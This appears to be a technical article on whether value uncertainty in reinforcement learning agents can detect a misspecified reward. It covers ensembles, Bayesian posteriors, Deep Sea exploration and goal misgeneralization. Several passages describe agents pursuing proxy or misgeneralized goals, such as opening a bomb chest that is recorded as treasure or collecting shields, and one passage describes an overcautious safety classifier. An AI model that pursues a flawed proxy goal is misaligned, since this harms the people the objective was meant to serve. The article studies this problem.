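# Whether value uncertainty in reinforcement learners can flag a misspecified objective

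## What value uncertainty measures and where a decisive factor can go missing

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. The true reward, which represents what the designer wants, is often hard to write down or measure, in which case the agent trains on a stand-in called the proxy reward. If the proxy leaves out or distorts something the true reward depends on, the objective is misspecified, and the agent can become very good at a task the designer did not want done.

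Many agents also compute how uncertain their predictions of future reward are, usually from the spread of several predictions of the same quantity. Designers use this value uncertainty to steer an agent towards places it has not tried, or away from actions that its data hardly cover. It could also flag an objective that has lost a decisive factor, meaning a feature of the situation that changes which behaviour is best under the true reward. If the spread rose wherever such a factor was missing, the agent could stop and ask before acting. But the spread responds to only some kinds of ignorance, so whether it rises depends largely on where the factor was lost.

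### Reward, policy and value

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ by its policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. It receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, and the value function is that expected sum. As Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, define it, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on is

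$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big].$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the actions the policy would choose there.

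Values at successive moments have to fit together, and the Bellman equation states how:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

A step that pays 1 and leads to a situation worth 10 is itself worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Learning algorithms turn the equation into an update. In temporal-difference learning the agent takes a step, compares its old estimate with what it has just seen, and moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way:

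$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains another estimate, so an error about a distant state spreads back to the states that lead to it, and uncertainty can spread the same way. The reward enters only through $r$. A factor that changes neither the recorded reward nor the recorded course of events therefore affects neither the value estimates nor their spread. Convergence proofs do not solve this problem. Murphy shows that value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update over all states of a known environment, shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ with every sweep. It converges to the correct values for whatever reward the designer supplied.

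### Ensembles and posteriors

An ensemble is a set of models that designers train separately for the same task. Each member returns its own estimate for a state and action, and the standard deviation of the $N$ estimates is the ensemble disagreement:

$$U(s,a) = \mathrm{std}\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_N(s,a)\big).$$

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the same formula to learned models of the environment and treats the members as a rough probability distribution with weight $1/N$ on each.

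Ensemble members trained identically would be identical, so their training has to differ in some way. The simplest choice is to start each network from different random weights and train all of them on the same data. The alternative, the bootstrap, trains each member on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Resampled members should disagree more where data are scarce, and *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that disagreement to penalize poorly covered actions.

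Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained networks on 20 independently drawn datasets with 10 random starts each, and compared the variation among these 200 networks with the disagreement inside an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble's members shared one dataset, so their disagreement reflected the variation due to random starts but not the variation due to which data were drawn. Bootstrapped ensembles also captured less than the full variation in their experiments.

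The other route is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates it to a posterior by Bayes' rule after each observation. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) places the prior on both the transitions and the rewards. Each possible environment implies a value function, so a posterior over environments is also a posterior over values, though computing it exactly usually takes too much computation. Ma and Lee's algorithm plans in the average environment under the current posterior and gives the agent an extra reward for going where uncertainty is high. For a broad class of priors, the uncertainty shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of observations $n$, so four times as much data halves it.

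With neural networks, the spread in places without data depends partly on design. A common device, the randomized prior, adds a fixed random function $g$ to each trainable network $f$. Training makes $f$ cancel $g$ wherever there are data, and the random differences should remain elsewhere. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on a simple curve-fitting task with gaps between clusters of points. A plain ten-member ensemble lost its spread inside the gaps, and so did a model that used the customary random network as $g$. When they instead built $g$ from cosine waves of random frequency, the spread remained and grew with distance from the data.

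### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which remains however much data of the same kind the agent collects. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) puts the contrast in terms of limits: epistemic uncertainty vanishes with infinite data, and aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the environment. The law of total variance separates them. Let $y$ be an outcome such as a reward, $x$ the situation, and $\theta$ the parameters of one ensemble member or one draw from the posterior. Then

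$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If one ensemble member predicts a mean of 7 and another predicts a mean of 9, each with a variance of 4, the average of their variances is 4, the variance of their means is 1, and the total is 5. The same split works for whole returns. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), each member predicts a distribution of future reward as a set of quantiles. Disagreement between members about the quantiles gives the epistemic part, and the variance of the averaged distribution gives the aleatoric part. The two parts are not independent in practice. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), noisier outcomes also raise epistemic uncertainty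 because each observation carries less information.

Neither term includes an error that all members share. Jiménez and colleagues explain this using the older decomposition of expected prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction. An ensemble has no access to the truth, so disagreement among its members can reflect at most the variance. They fitted a deep ensemble to a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all the members missed the wiggles in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The aleatoric estimate rose because the networks fitted their own systematic error as noise. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise users to read epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

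Whether bias counts as "epistemic" uncertainty is partly a matter of convention. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) includes it as systematic epistemic uncertainty and lists a change between training and test data separately. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) observes that most practitioners ignore misspecification, so their epistemic uncertainty does not include it. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) gives a more hopeful answer to Jiménez and colleagues. It accepts as a theorem that the spread of a calibrated model cannot encode bias, but maintains that users can still trust such a model locally, where the calibration holds.

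This literature concerns errors in predicting the recorded outcome $y$. Held-out data can expose these errors, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend using it to check for them. A misspecified reward is a different problem. A model may predict the recorded reward without bias and still mislead, because that reward does not measure what the designer wants.

### Four places where a factor can drop out

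A factor that decides whether behaviour is good can be missing from the recorded reward, the agent's observations, the variation it met in training, or the set of rewards it treats as possible. A small invented example quantifies each case.

A hospital robot carries supplies along corridor A or corridor B. Each trip is a complete task, so the value of a corridor is the expected reward of one trip. The recorded reward averages 8 for A and 5 for B, with noise of standard deviation 2. The robot wakes patients on half of its trips through A, which is worth −20 to the owner each time. The true value of A is therefore $8 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 20 = -2$ per trip, 7 less than B.

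Suppose first that the recorded reward ignores the patients, which is misspecification in the strict sense. After $n$ trips, the standard error of A's estimated value is $2/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls from 0.2 at 100 trips to 0.02 at 10,000. A well-built ensemble or posterior would give this standard error as its epistemic uncertainty. More data therefore makes the robot more certain about the wrong corridor, while the loss stays at 7. No analysis of the log can reveal the problem, because no number in the log depends on whether anyone woke up.

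If the reward includes the cost but the robot can no longer see patients, the robot faces what Murphy calls a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the world's state. Recorded rewards for A now cluster around 8 on quiet trips and $-12$ on the others. Their variance is $4 + 100 = 104$, where the 100 comes from the patients, and their standard deviation is about 10.2. The standard error is larger than before but falls at the same rate, from 1.02 at 100 trips to 0.10 at 10,000.

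The average comes out right in this version, so the robot soon moves to B. It still forgoes something. A robot that could check the ward before setting out would use A when nobody was there to wake and B otherwise, for an average of 6.5 against the 5 it earns by always taking B. Epistemic uncertainty gives no sign of this missed gain. The only trace is in the aleatoric term, which stays at 104 where it would be 4 with a sensor, and a corridor with a faulty door that opened at random could produce the same two clusters. What counts as irreducible noise depends on what the agent can observe. (In records of medical treatment, where the unseen factor also influenced which action somebody took, even the average can be wrong; statisticians call this hidden confounding.)

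In the third version, the reward and the sensors are both correct, but the ward was empty throughout training. Every ensemble member learns that A is worth 8, which is correct for an empty ward. Their predictions for an occupied ward depend on how they extrapolate. Let each member predict A's reward as $b + wx$, with $x = 1$ when patients are present and $x = 0$ when they are not. Training moves $b$ to 8 but leaves $w$ unchanged, because the gradient for $w$ contains the factor $x$, which was always zero. Each member therefore still has its starting $w$ when patients arrive. If the designers drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the members predict 8 give or take 0.1 for a trip that is really worth $-12$. With a standard deviation of 20, the members would disagree by about 20, enough to warn the robot. Resampling the log doesn't help, because no resample contains a patient.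 The same problem occurs in a deep network in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' curve, where the spread is lost in the gaps.

This third failure is not misspecification in the strict sense, since the reward would have subtracted 20 for every disturbance. It is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains this with two sets of network weights that score equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. The network's built-in tendencies and random starting weights determine which set training finds.

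One of their experiments used a grid world where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Training on more varied 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, prevented this without any change to the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes misgeneralization from misspecification, noting that an agent can misgeneralize even if its designers specified its goal perfectly. In the best-known case, an agent in the game CoinRun ran past the coin after researchers moved it.

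The fourth place matters for agents that treat the reward itself as unknown and try to infer it from people. Such an agent needs a set of candidate rewards to choose from. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common form for reward models, the models that predict from human judgements how good an output is:

$$r_{\eta}(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y).$$

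Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\phi$ is a list of features of the two, and $\eta$ contains a weight for each feature. With the list fixed, the candidates are all the possible weightings. If no combination of the features tracks some factor, no choice of $\eta$ can account for it, and uncertainty about $\eta$ covers only how to weigh the listed features. For the hospital robot, the list might include travel time and battery use but not patients' sleep. In a language model, $\phi$ is a learned vector, with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, so it is much harder to tell whether a factor is absent.

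### What a posterior does when every candidate is wrong

Statisticians have a general result for this last situation. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a candidate distribution $p_\theta$ accounts for data that really come from $p_0$:

$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, analysed the case where a single candidate has the smallest divergence from the truth. The posterior then shrinks onto that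 candidate, even if it is far from the truth. This happens because each observation shifts the log odds between two candidates, on average, by the difference between their divergences. After $n$ observations, the log odds favour the better of two bad candidates by about $n$ times that difference.

The corridor shows how fast this can go. Let the owner rate every trip, and let the ratings reflect the patients, so that ratings for A average $-2$. The robot has two candidates for what the owner values, neither of which involves sleep. Under one of them A is worth 6, under the other 8, and both assume normal noise of standard deviation 2. With such noise the average shift in log odds per trip is

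$$\frac{(-2-8)^2 - (-2-6)^2}{2\times 2^2} = \frac{100-64}{8} = 4.5$$

in favour of 6. From even odds, the expected lead after 100 trips is 450 on the log scale, which is certainty for any practical purpose. The posterior spread of A's value started at 1 and has fallen to nothing. Both candidates rank A above B, so the robot was going to take the wrong corridor whichever of them won.

This robot's log still contains evidence of trouble, because the ratings average 8 points below the prediction. A routine comparison of predictions with ratings would reveal that gap at once. The same comparison would show no problem in the first version of the story, because the recorded reward ignores the patients and the predictions match it accurately.

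Could the robot recover by considering a third candidate, under which sleep matters and A is worth $-2$? Only if the prior gave it some weight. Bayes' rule for a candidate $h$ and data $D$ is

$$P(h\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(D\mid h')\,P(h')},$$

and if $P(h) = 0$ the numerator is zero for every possible $D$. A prior of one in a million would have been enough. The third candidate would start about 13 behind in log odds and gain 8 per trip on average, and within 100 trips it would almost surely be in front. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, state the general version: if the truth lies at a distance from the model and the prior puts all its mass on the model, the posterior does the same.

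For independent data, the main conditions in the 2012 version of the result are that the observations come from one fixed distribution, the divergence of the closest candidate is finite, the prior puts some mass around that candidate, statistical tests can distinguish the more distant candidates from the truth as data accumulate, and the predictions vary smoothly with the parameters. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior mass near the closest candidate is not sufficient by itself.

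Two or more candidates may also tie for closest, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not settle. If the robot's two candidates valued A at 6 and at $-10$, both would be 8 away from the true average. The log odds would wander with no trend, and the robot would swing between being nearly certain that A is good and nearly certain that it is terrible.

Even when the posterior settles, its width can be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model that assumes a variance of 1 for data whose real variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior centres on the right mean, but its intervals are too narrow by a factor of $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ exceeds 1. The same happens to a robot that cannot see the patients and assumes the rewards have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 10.2. After 100 trips, its reported uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 1.02, and its 95 per cent interval contains the true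 average only about 30 per cent of the time.

Independence is the difficult condition for reinforcement learners, because an agent's choices determine what it sees next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners who act on a wrong model and update it on the consequences, and point out that such learners' actions sometimes never converge. The corridor has a milder form of this problem. A robot that gives up on A after a few bad trips collects no more data there, and its uncertainty about A stays high simply because it stopped going.

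## Hard exploration tasks with the right reward

The robot that gave up on corridor A could have gone back now and then to check it. Exploration methods make an agent do this by sending it where its value estimates are still uncertain. Researchers developed most measures of value uncertainty for this purpose, and usually test them on tasks where the reward is correct but very hard to find.

### Deep Sea

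*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, Deep Sea, which is an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and sinks one row per step, moving one column to the left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent opens it only by moving right at all $N$ steps. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and each move left gives 0. The chest holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Which of the two actions leads right is set at random in each cell, so the agent has to learn it separately for each one.

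An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$, which is about once in a million episodes for $N = 20$ and about once in $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. Taking the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally, still the most common way to explore, is no faster, because the small penalties push the agent to the left. A purely greedy agent never reaches the chest, because the treasure and bomb average out to zero and the trip carries a penalty. An agent that looks only for information it can gain on the next step also never reaches it. Once it knows what both actions do in the first cell, moving right from there carries a penalty and teaches it nothing new.

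An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside needs at most $N$ episodes, since every trip teaches it the correct action in at least one more cell of the diagonal. An agent that guesses "treasure" or "bomb" at random before each episode, and acts on that guess throughout, needs at most $2N$ on average. For $N = 20$, that means 40 episodes instead of a million. Both agents take a series of penalized, uninformative steps to learn something at the end, which Osband et al. call deep exploration.

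### How an ensemble finds the chest

In a large environment the agent cannot list the possibilities and guess among them, but it can pick from an ensemble of value functions instead. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a widely used algorithm that estimates $Q$ with a neural network. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues split the end of such a network into several heads, each with its own estimate of $Q$. At the start of each episode the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends. All the heads can then learn from the result.

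Suppose that $N = 20$ and the agent has learned the way down the first ten cells of the diagonal, but has never moved right from the next cell. The heads have no data on that move, so their estimates of its value differ. Let one head's estimate be 0.3 and the others' about 0. Temporal-difference updates carry the 0.3 back up the diagonal, subtracting 0.0005 for each move, so this head's estimate for the trip is 0.295 from the start. Its estimate for going left is 0, so in the next episode that uses this head, the agent goes down the diagonal and tries the new move. It finds no reward there, training corrects the estimate, and the same process can repeat one cell further on.

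This works as long as some head is optimistic at each new cell. No head needs to start with the right policy, which would be extremely unlikely. Two design choices preserve the optimism as it propagates back to earlier cells. Each head computes its targets from its own later estimates, so the other heads' lower estimates do not dilute it. The agent also follows one head for the whole episode. When Osband and colleagues compared this with a version that picked a new head at every step, only the version that followed one head per episode scaled well to long chains of states. On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, although the two peaked at similar scores.

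The 2016 algorithm relied on random starting weights to make the heads differ. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified a weakness in this approach. If an agent has only ever received rewards of zero, every head may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never seen, so none has an optimistic estimate. The paper's remedy, the randomized prior, leaves some heads with high estimates wherever there are no data.

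"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested 20-member ensembles on $N \times N$ Deep Sea grids, with $N$ from 5 to 60, for up to 500,000 episodes and with five random seeds. Ensembles without random priors beat random dithering but failed on the large grids. With the priors, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. At that rate, learning would take about eight times as long when $N$ doubles from 20 to 40, compared with a million times as long for random play. In a harder task, swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart, only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward.

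### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The ensemble passes uncertainty back through its individual estimates. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, wrote down an equation that does it directly. Let $\mu$ be the mean reward of a step and $P$ the transition probabilities, both unknown, and let the variances and expectations below refer to the agent's posterior. The local uncertainty of a step is

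$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(s,a)\big) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)\big]}.$$

The first term covers what the agent does not know about the immediate reward. The second covers what it does not know about where the step leads, scaled by the largest possible return $Q_{\max}$, since a wrong guess about the next state could cost that much. The uncertainty Bellman equation then adds up local uncertainties along the future path:

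$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,u(s',a').$$

The uncertainty Bellman equation has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation, with local uncertainty in place of reward. O'Donoghue and his co-authors proved that its solution $u$ is at least the posterior variance of $Q$ if rewards are bounded and the agent cannot visit the same state twice in one episode.

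Suppose the agent in Deep Sea already knows what every action does and is uncertain only about the chest's reward. If that reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its variance is 1. Under the policy of always moving right, $\nu$ is zero everywhere except at the chest, and the equation carries the variance of 1 back unchanged along the diagonal, so the value of the first move is as uncertain as the chest's reward. Under a policy that moves at random, the uncertainty halves at every step back from the chest, and almost none of it reaches the start.

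Variances can be added in this way, unlike standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one reward of variance $\sigma^2$ with an action that leads to a chain of $H$ rewards, each of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of either action, the estimated total reward has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Many exploration methods instead add a bonus at each step proportional to the standard deviation, and for the chain these bonuses sum to $\sqrt{H}$ times the right amount. An agent using such a method has to try the chain $H$ times as often before the total bonus falls as low as it does for the single reward.

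How fast the uncertainty falls is important for what follows. With normally distributed rewards and standard priors,

$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\,|S|}{n(s,a)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the reward noise and $|S|$ is the number of states the action can lead to. The size of the reward the agent has found does not appear, and neither does its sign.

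Neural networks violate several assumptions of the proof, so O'Donoghue and his co-authors call their deep version a heuristic. It still improved on DQN with random dithering in 51 of 57 Atari games. A variant that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time raised the median score from 79 to 126 per cent of human performance.

### Recent methods

Diaz-Bone and colleagues asked in 2026 why such methods remain unreliable with deep networks, and found three problems. One is the loss of spread in the gaps between data, which they addressed with priors made of cosine waves. On eight standard regression datasets, these priors were better than a bootstrapped ensemble at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones that the model predicted badly, scoring 0.844 against 0.734 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But they were worse at ranking errors by size, with a correlation between uncertainty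 and actual error of 0.18, against 0.30 for the ensemble.

The second problem arises when temporal-difference learning meets a fixed prior $g$. The trainable network then has to fit

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

in place of $r$, and because $g$ is random, the difference acts as noise in the reward. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, uses three networks to avoid this. One learns the value from the reward alone. Another learns to cancel the prior at visited states, so that whatever it fails to cancel measures novelty. The third adds up the novelty the agent could reach later. The exploring policy then maximizes the sum of value and novelty.

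The third problem is that what counts as novel keeps changing as the agent explores, and networks that have trained for a long time lose some of their ability to adapt. DEVOTE therefore moves its exploration networks partway back to random weights at regular intervals. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the agent with these resets continued into the other arm, while the agent without them stalled in the part it had already explored.

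The main comparison used five seeds per task. In a 50 by 50 Deep Sea without any task reward, each method had 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes, to visit as many cells as possible. DEVOTE matched the best competing method in Deep Sea and beat all competing methods in a spiral maze and with a simulated running cheetah. An ensemble with the older randomized priors did well in the maze but gained little in the other two tasks, so the 2018 result does not carry over to every setting and budget.

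Ma and Lee keep an explicit posterior, which is feasible in small environments. Many earlier methods add an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. Their algorithm, EUBRL, takes a weighted average instead:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}} = (1-p)\,\hat r + p\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad p = \mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the step. When $p$ is close to 1, the agent almost ignores its reward estimate, which is still unreliable. As visits accumulate, $p$ falls and the agent comes to rely mainly on the estimated reward.

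On two classic small benchmarks, EUBRL scored only slightly higher than the best earlier methods (3,473 against 3,465 and 395 against 394, averaged over 500 seeds). The difference was larger on a stochastic Deep Sea, where moves sometimes go wrong, the treasure gives a noisy reward, and a decoy in the opposite corner gives an equally noisy reward that averages zero. A version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved this task in all 20 runs at every grid size tested.

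Ma and Lee also proved that the algorithm's total shortfall from the best policy grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, which is close to the best any algorithm can achieve. The guarantee requires a suitable prior. In their example with two actions, the prior is confident but wrong, so uncertainty is low from the start, and with high probability the agent keeps choosing the worse action for an unbounded number of steps.

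### Exploration and new levels

Exploration can also help an agent in situations it will only meet later. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained agents on a 5 by 5 grid, always starting from the same corner, and then tested them from another corner. Agents that explored by sometimes acting at random and agents that preferred rarely tried actions both learned the training route quickly. Only the second group reliably found the best route from the new corner, because it had already learned about cells off the training route.

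EDE, a method for larger problems, trains an ensemble in which each member predicts a whole distribution of returns. The agent gets a bonus for only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. EDE was trained on some levels of Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and tested on the full range. Its median score over five runs was almost three times that of the same learner without the ensemble and bonus. Bootstrapped DQN and another ensemble method that used total uncertainty did worse than plain DQN. In Procgen, the same situation can lead to higher returns in one level than in another, and the agent can't always tell which level it is in. More visits do not remove that part of the spread in returns, so exploring to reduce it is wasted effort.

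EDE did not help in every game, and Jiang and colleagues do not present exploration as the only route to generalization. Where EDE helped, it did so through the data the agent gathered in training, which is different from using an ensemble to flag unseen levels.

### The same agents with a bad objective

All these results depend on the reward being correct. Suppose the chest in Deep Sea holds a bomb, but the recorded reward for opening it is still 1, the same as for treasure. This proxy reward ignores what the chest contains, which is the one factor that determines whether the agent should go to it.

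Every algorithm above learns only from the state, the action, the recorded reward and the next state. Suppose one copy of an agent runs in a grid with real treasure, and another copy with the same random seed runs in a grid with the miscounted bomb. As long as the explosion changes nothing the agent can observe, both copies receive identical data, so they make the same moves and compute the same uncertainty in every episode. The table gives the standard deviation of the value of always moving right, for an agent that already knows what the actions do.

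| Contents of the chest | Recorded reward | True reward | Uncertainty before first visit | Uncertainty after first visit | Later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Opens it every time |
| Bomb, recorded correctly | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Stays away |
| Bomb, recorded as treasure | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Opens it every time |

The uncertainty is the same in all three rows. It attracts the agent to the chest and disappears once the agent has looked inside. The estimated value, not the uncertainty, keeps the agent away from the correctly recorded bomb, and in the last row that estimate is wrong. If the payoff were noisy, the uncertainty would fade gradually, as it did for corridor A, whether or not the payoff meant anything good.

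Better exploration makes the outcome worse in this case. Over 10,000 episodes with $N = 20$, an agent that moves at random has about a 1 per cent chance of ever opening the chest. An agent that explores efficiently opens it within about 40 episodes and then returns to it in nearly every later episode, losing about 1 under the true reward each time. Ma and Lee's guarantee would still hold, because it measures the shortfall from the best policy under the recorded reward, and that policy opens the chest.

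If the bomb were visible, the agent might notice something odd, depending on how it measures novelty. The deep version of the uncertainty Bellman equation estimates visit counts from the features that the network has learned for predicting value. O'Donoghue and colleagues see this as an advantage because the network learns to ignore changes in the picture that don't affect the return. But if the recorded reward ignores bombs, a bomb doesn't affect the return either, so the network could learn to treat a chest with a bomb and a chest without one as the same state, and count visits to one as experience of the other. DEVOTE's novelty signal does not use the reward, so it could register the bomb as new. But the agent would respond by going to look at the bomb, and the signal would fade in the usual way.

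If the sign of the bonus were reversed, so that the agent discounted values by their uncertainty, the agent would at first avoid the chest, but it would also avoid a chest with real treasure.

### What exploration can still reveal

Exploration does expose the problem to a supervisor who can recognize it. Suppose a supervisor watches one episode in 100, chosen at random, and would know a bomb on sight. The supervisor can expect to see one go off within about 140 episodes if the agent explores efficiently, compared with about 100 million if it moves at random. The supervisor is also most likely to notice the problem where it matters most, because the agent keeps returning to places that the proxy overrates. A supervisor could easily miss the agent's few visits to a harmful place with a low recorded reward, but the agent would do little damage there.

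A reward that records the missing factor somewhere can replace the supervisor. In the simplest case, the reward records the bomb correctly, and one visit is enough to put the agent off. In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' more complex AntMaze task, a four-legged robot earns a steady reward for moving straight towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path, so this reward alone leads the robot into the wall. The full reward also includes 2,500 for reaching the goal. DEVOTE earned the highest return of the methods tested because its exploration took the robot around the wall to a place where the reward corrected the misleading signal.

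Designers can also reuse the exploration data. If they discover the bomb and correct the reward, they can recompute the rewards of stored episodes and retrain the agent without setting off another bomb, provided the log shows what was in the chest. The agent has to reach the chest to produce these episodes, so a simulator is the safest place to collect them.

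## Unseen game levels with the right reward

A simulator also lets an agent run into a danger many times without real damage and receive the correct penalty each time. The agent may still struggle to recognize the same danger in new surroundings. OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, compares this task to knowing not to touch a hot oven in an unfamiliar room. In this case the agent lacks only data, so value uncertainty has a fair chance of giving a useful warning.

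### Lava in small gridworlds

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 5 by 5 grids with walls, one lava cell and one goal. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for touching the lava, and either ended the episode. An agent that did neither within 50 steps received 0. They varied the number of training grids from 1 to 1,000 and tested the agents on new grids, with no further learning. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3 by 3 area around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

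A single DQN that had learned to play 1,000 training grids almost perfectly still walked into lava on some new grids. Kenton and his co-authors trained nine DQNs from different starting weights, averaged their Q-values and took the action with the highest average. In one example, one member on its own would have stepped into the lava, but a safe move had the highest average. If eight members assign a step a value of −0.8 and the ninth assigns it 1, the mean is −0.6, and the ninth member's mistake does no harm. Averaging reduced catastrophes significantly but did not eliminate them.

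They also trained a classifier on past catastrophes and used it to block any action it rated more than 50 per cent likely to end in one. This reduced catastrophes too, but with more than 100 training grids the agent solved fewer new grids than plain DQN. This may be because the classifier was overcautious, since an episode ended early if it blocked every action.

Averaging the nine members' values cancels errors that they make independently, but it doesn't use their disagreement as a warning. The agent acts only on the average, whether the members agree or are sharply divided. *Leave no Trace* (2017), an earlier method for deciding when a robot should abandon an attempt and reset, gives some reason to think that much of the ensemble's benefit comes from cancelling errors. It compared optimistic, realistic and pessimistic ways of combining an ensemble of value functions. Only the optimistic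 rule explored efficiently in a gridworld. In continuous control tasks, the choice made little difference, which suggests that the ensemble helped mainly by making predictions in novel states less biased.

### Predicting a fall in CoinRun

OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. In OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, baseline agents struggled to generalize from 500 training levels. The original game rewards only the coin, so the value function estimates the chance of completing the level, discounted for time, as *Understanding RL Vision* points out. A longer version of Kenton and colleagues' paper, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), used a simplified CoinRun with a penalty of 5 for falling into lava or running out of time.

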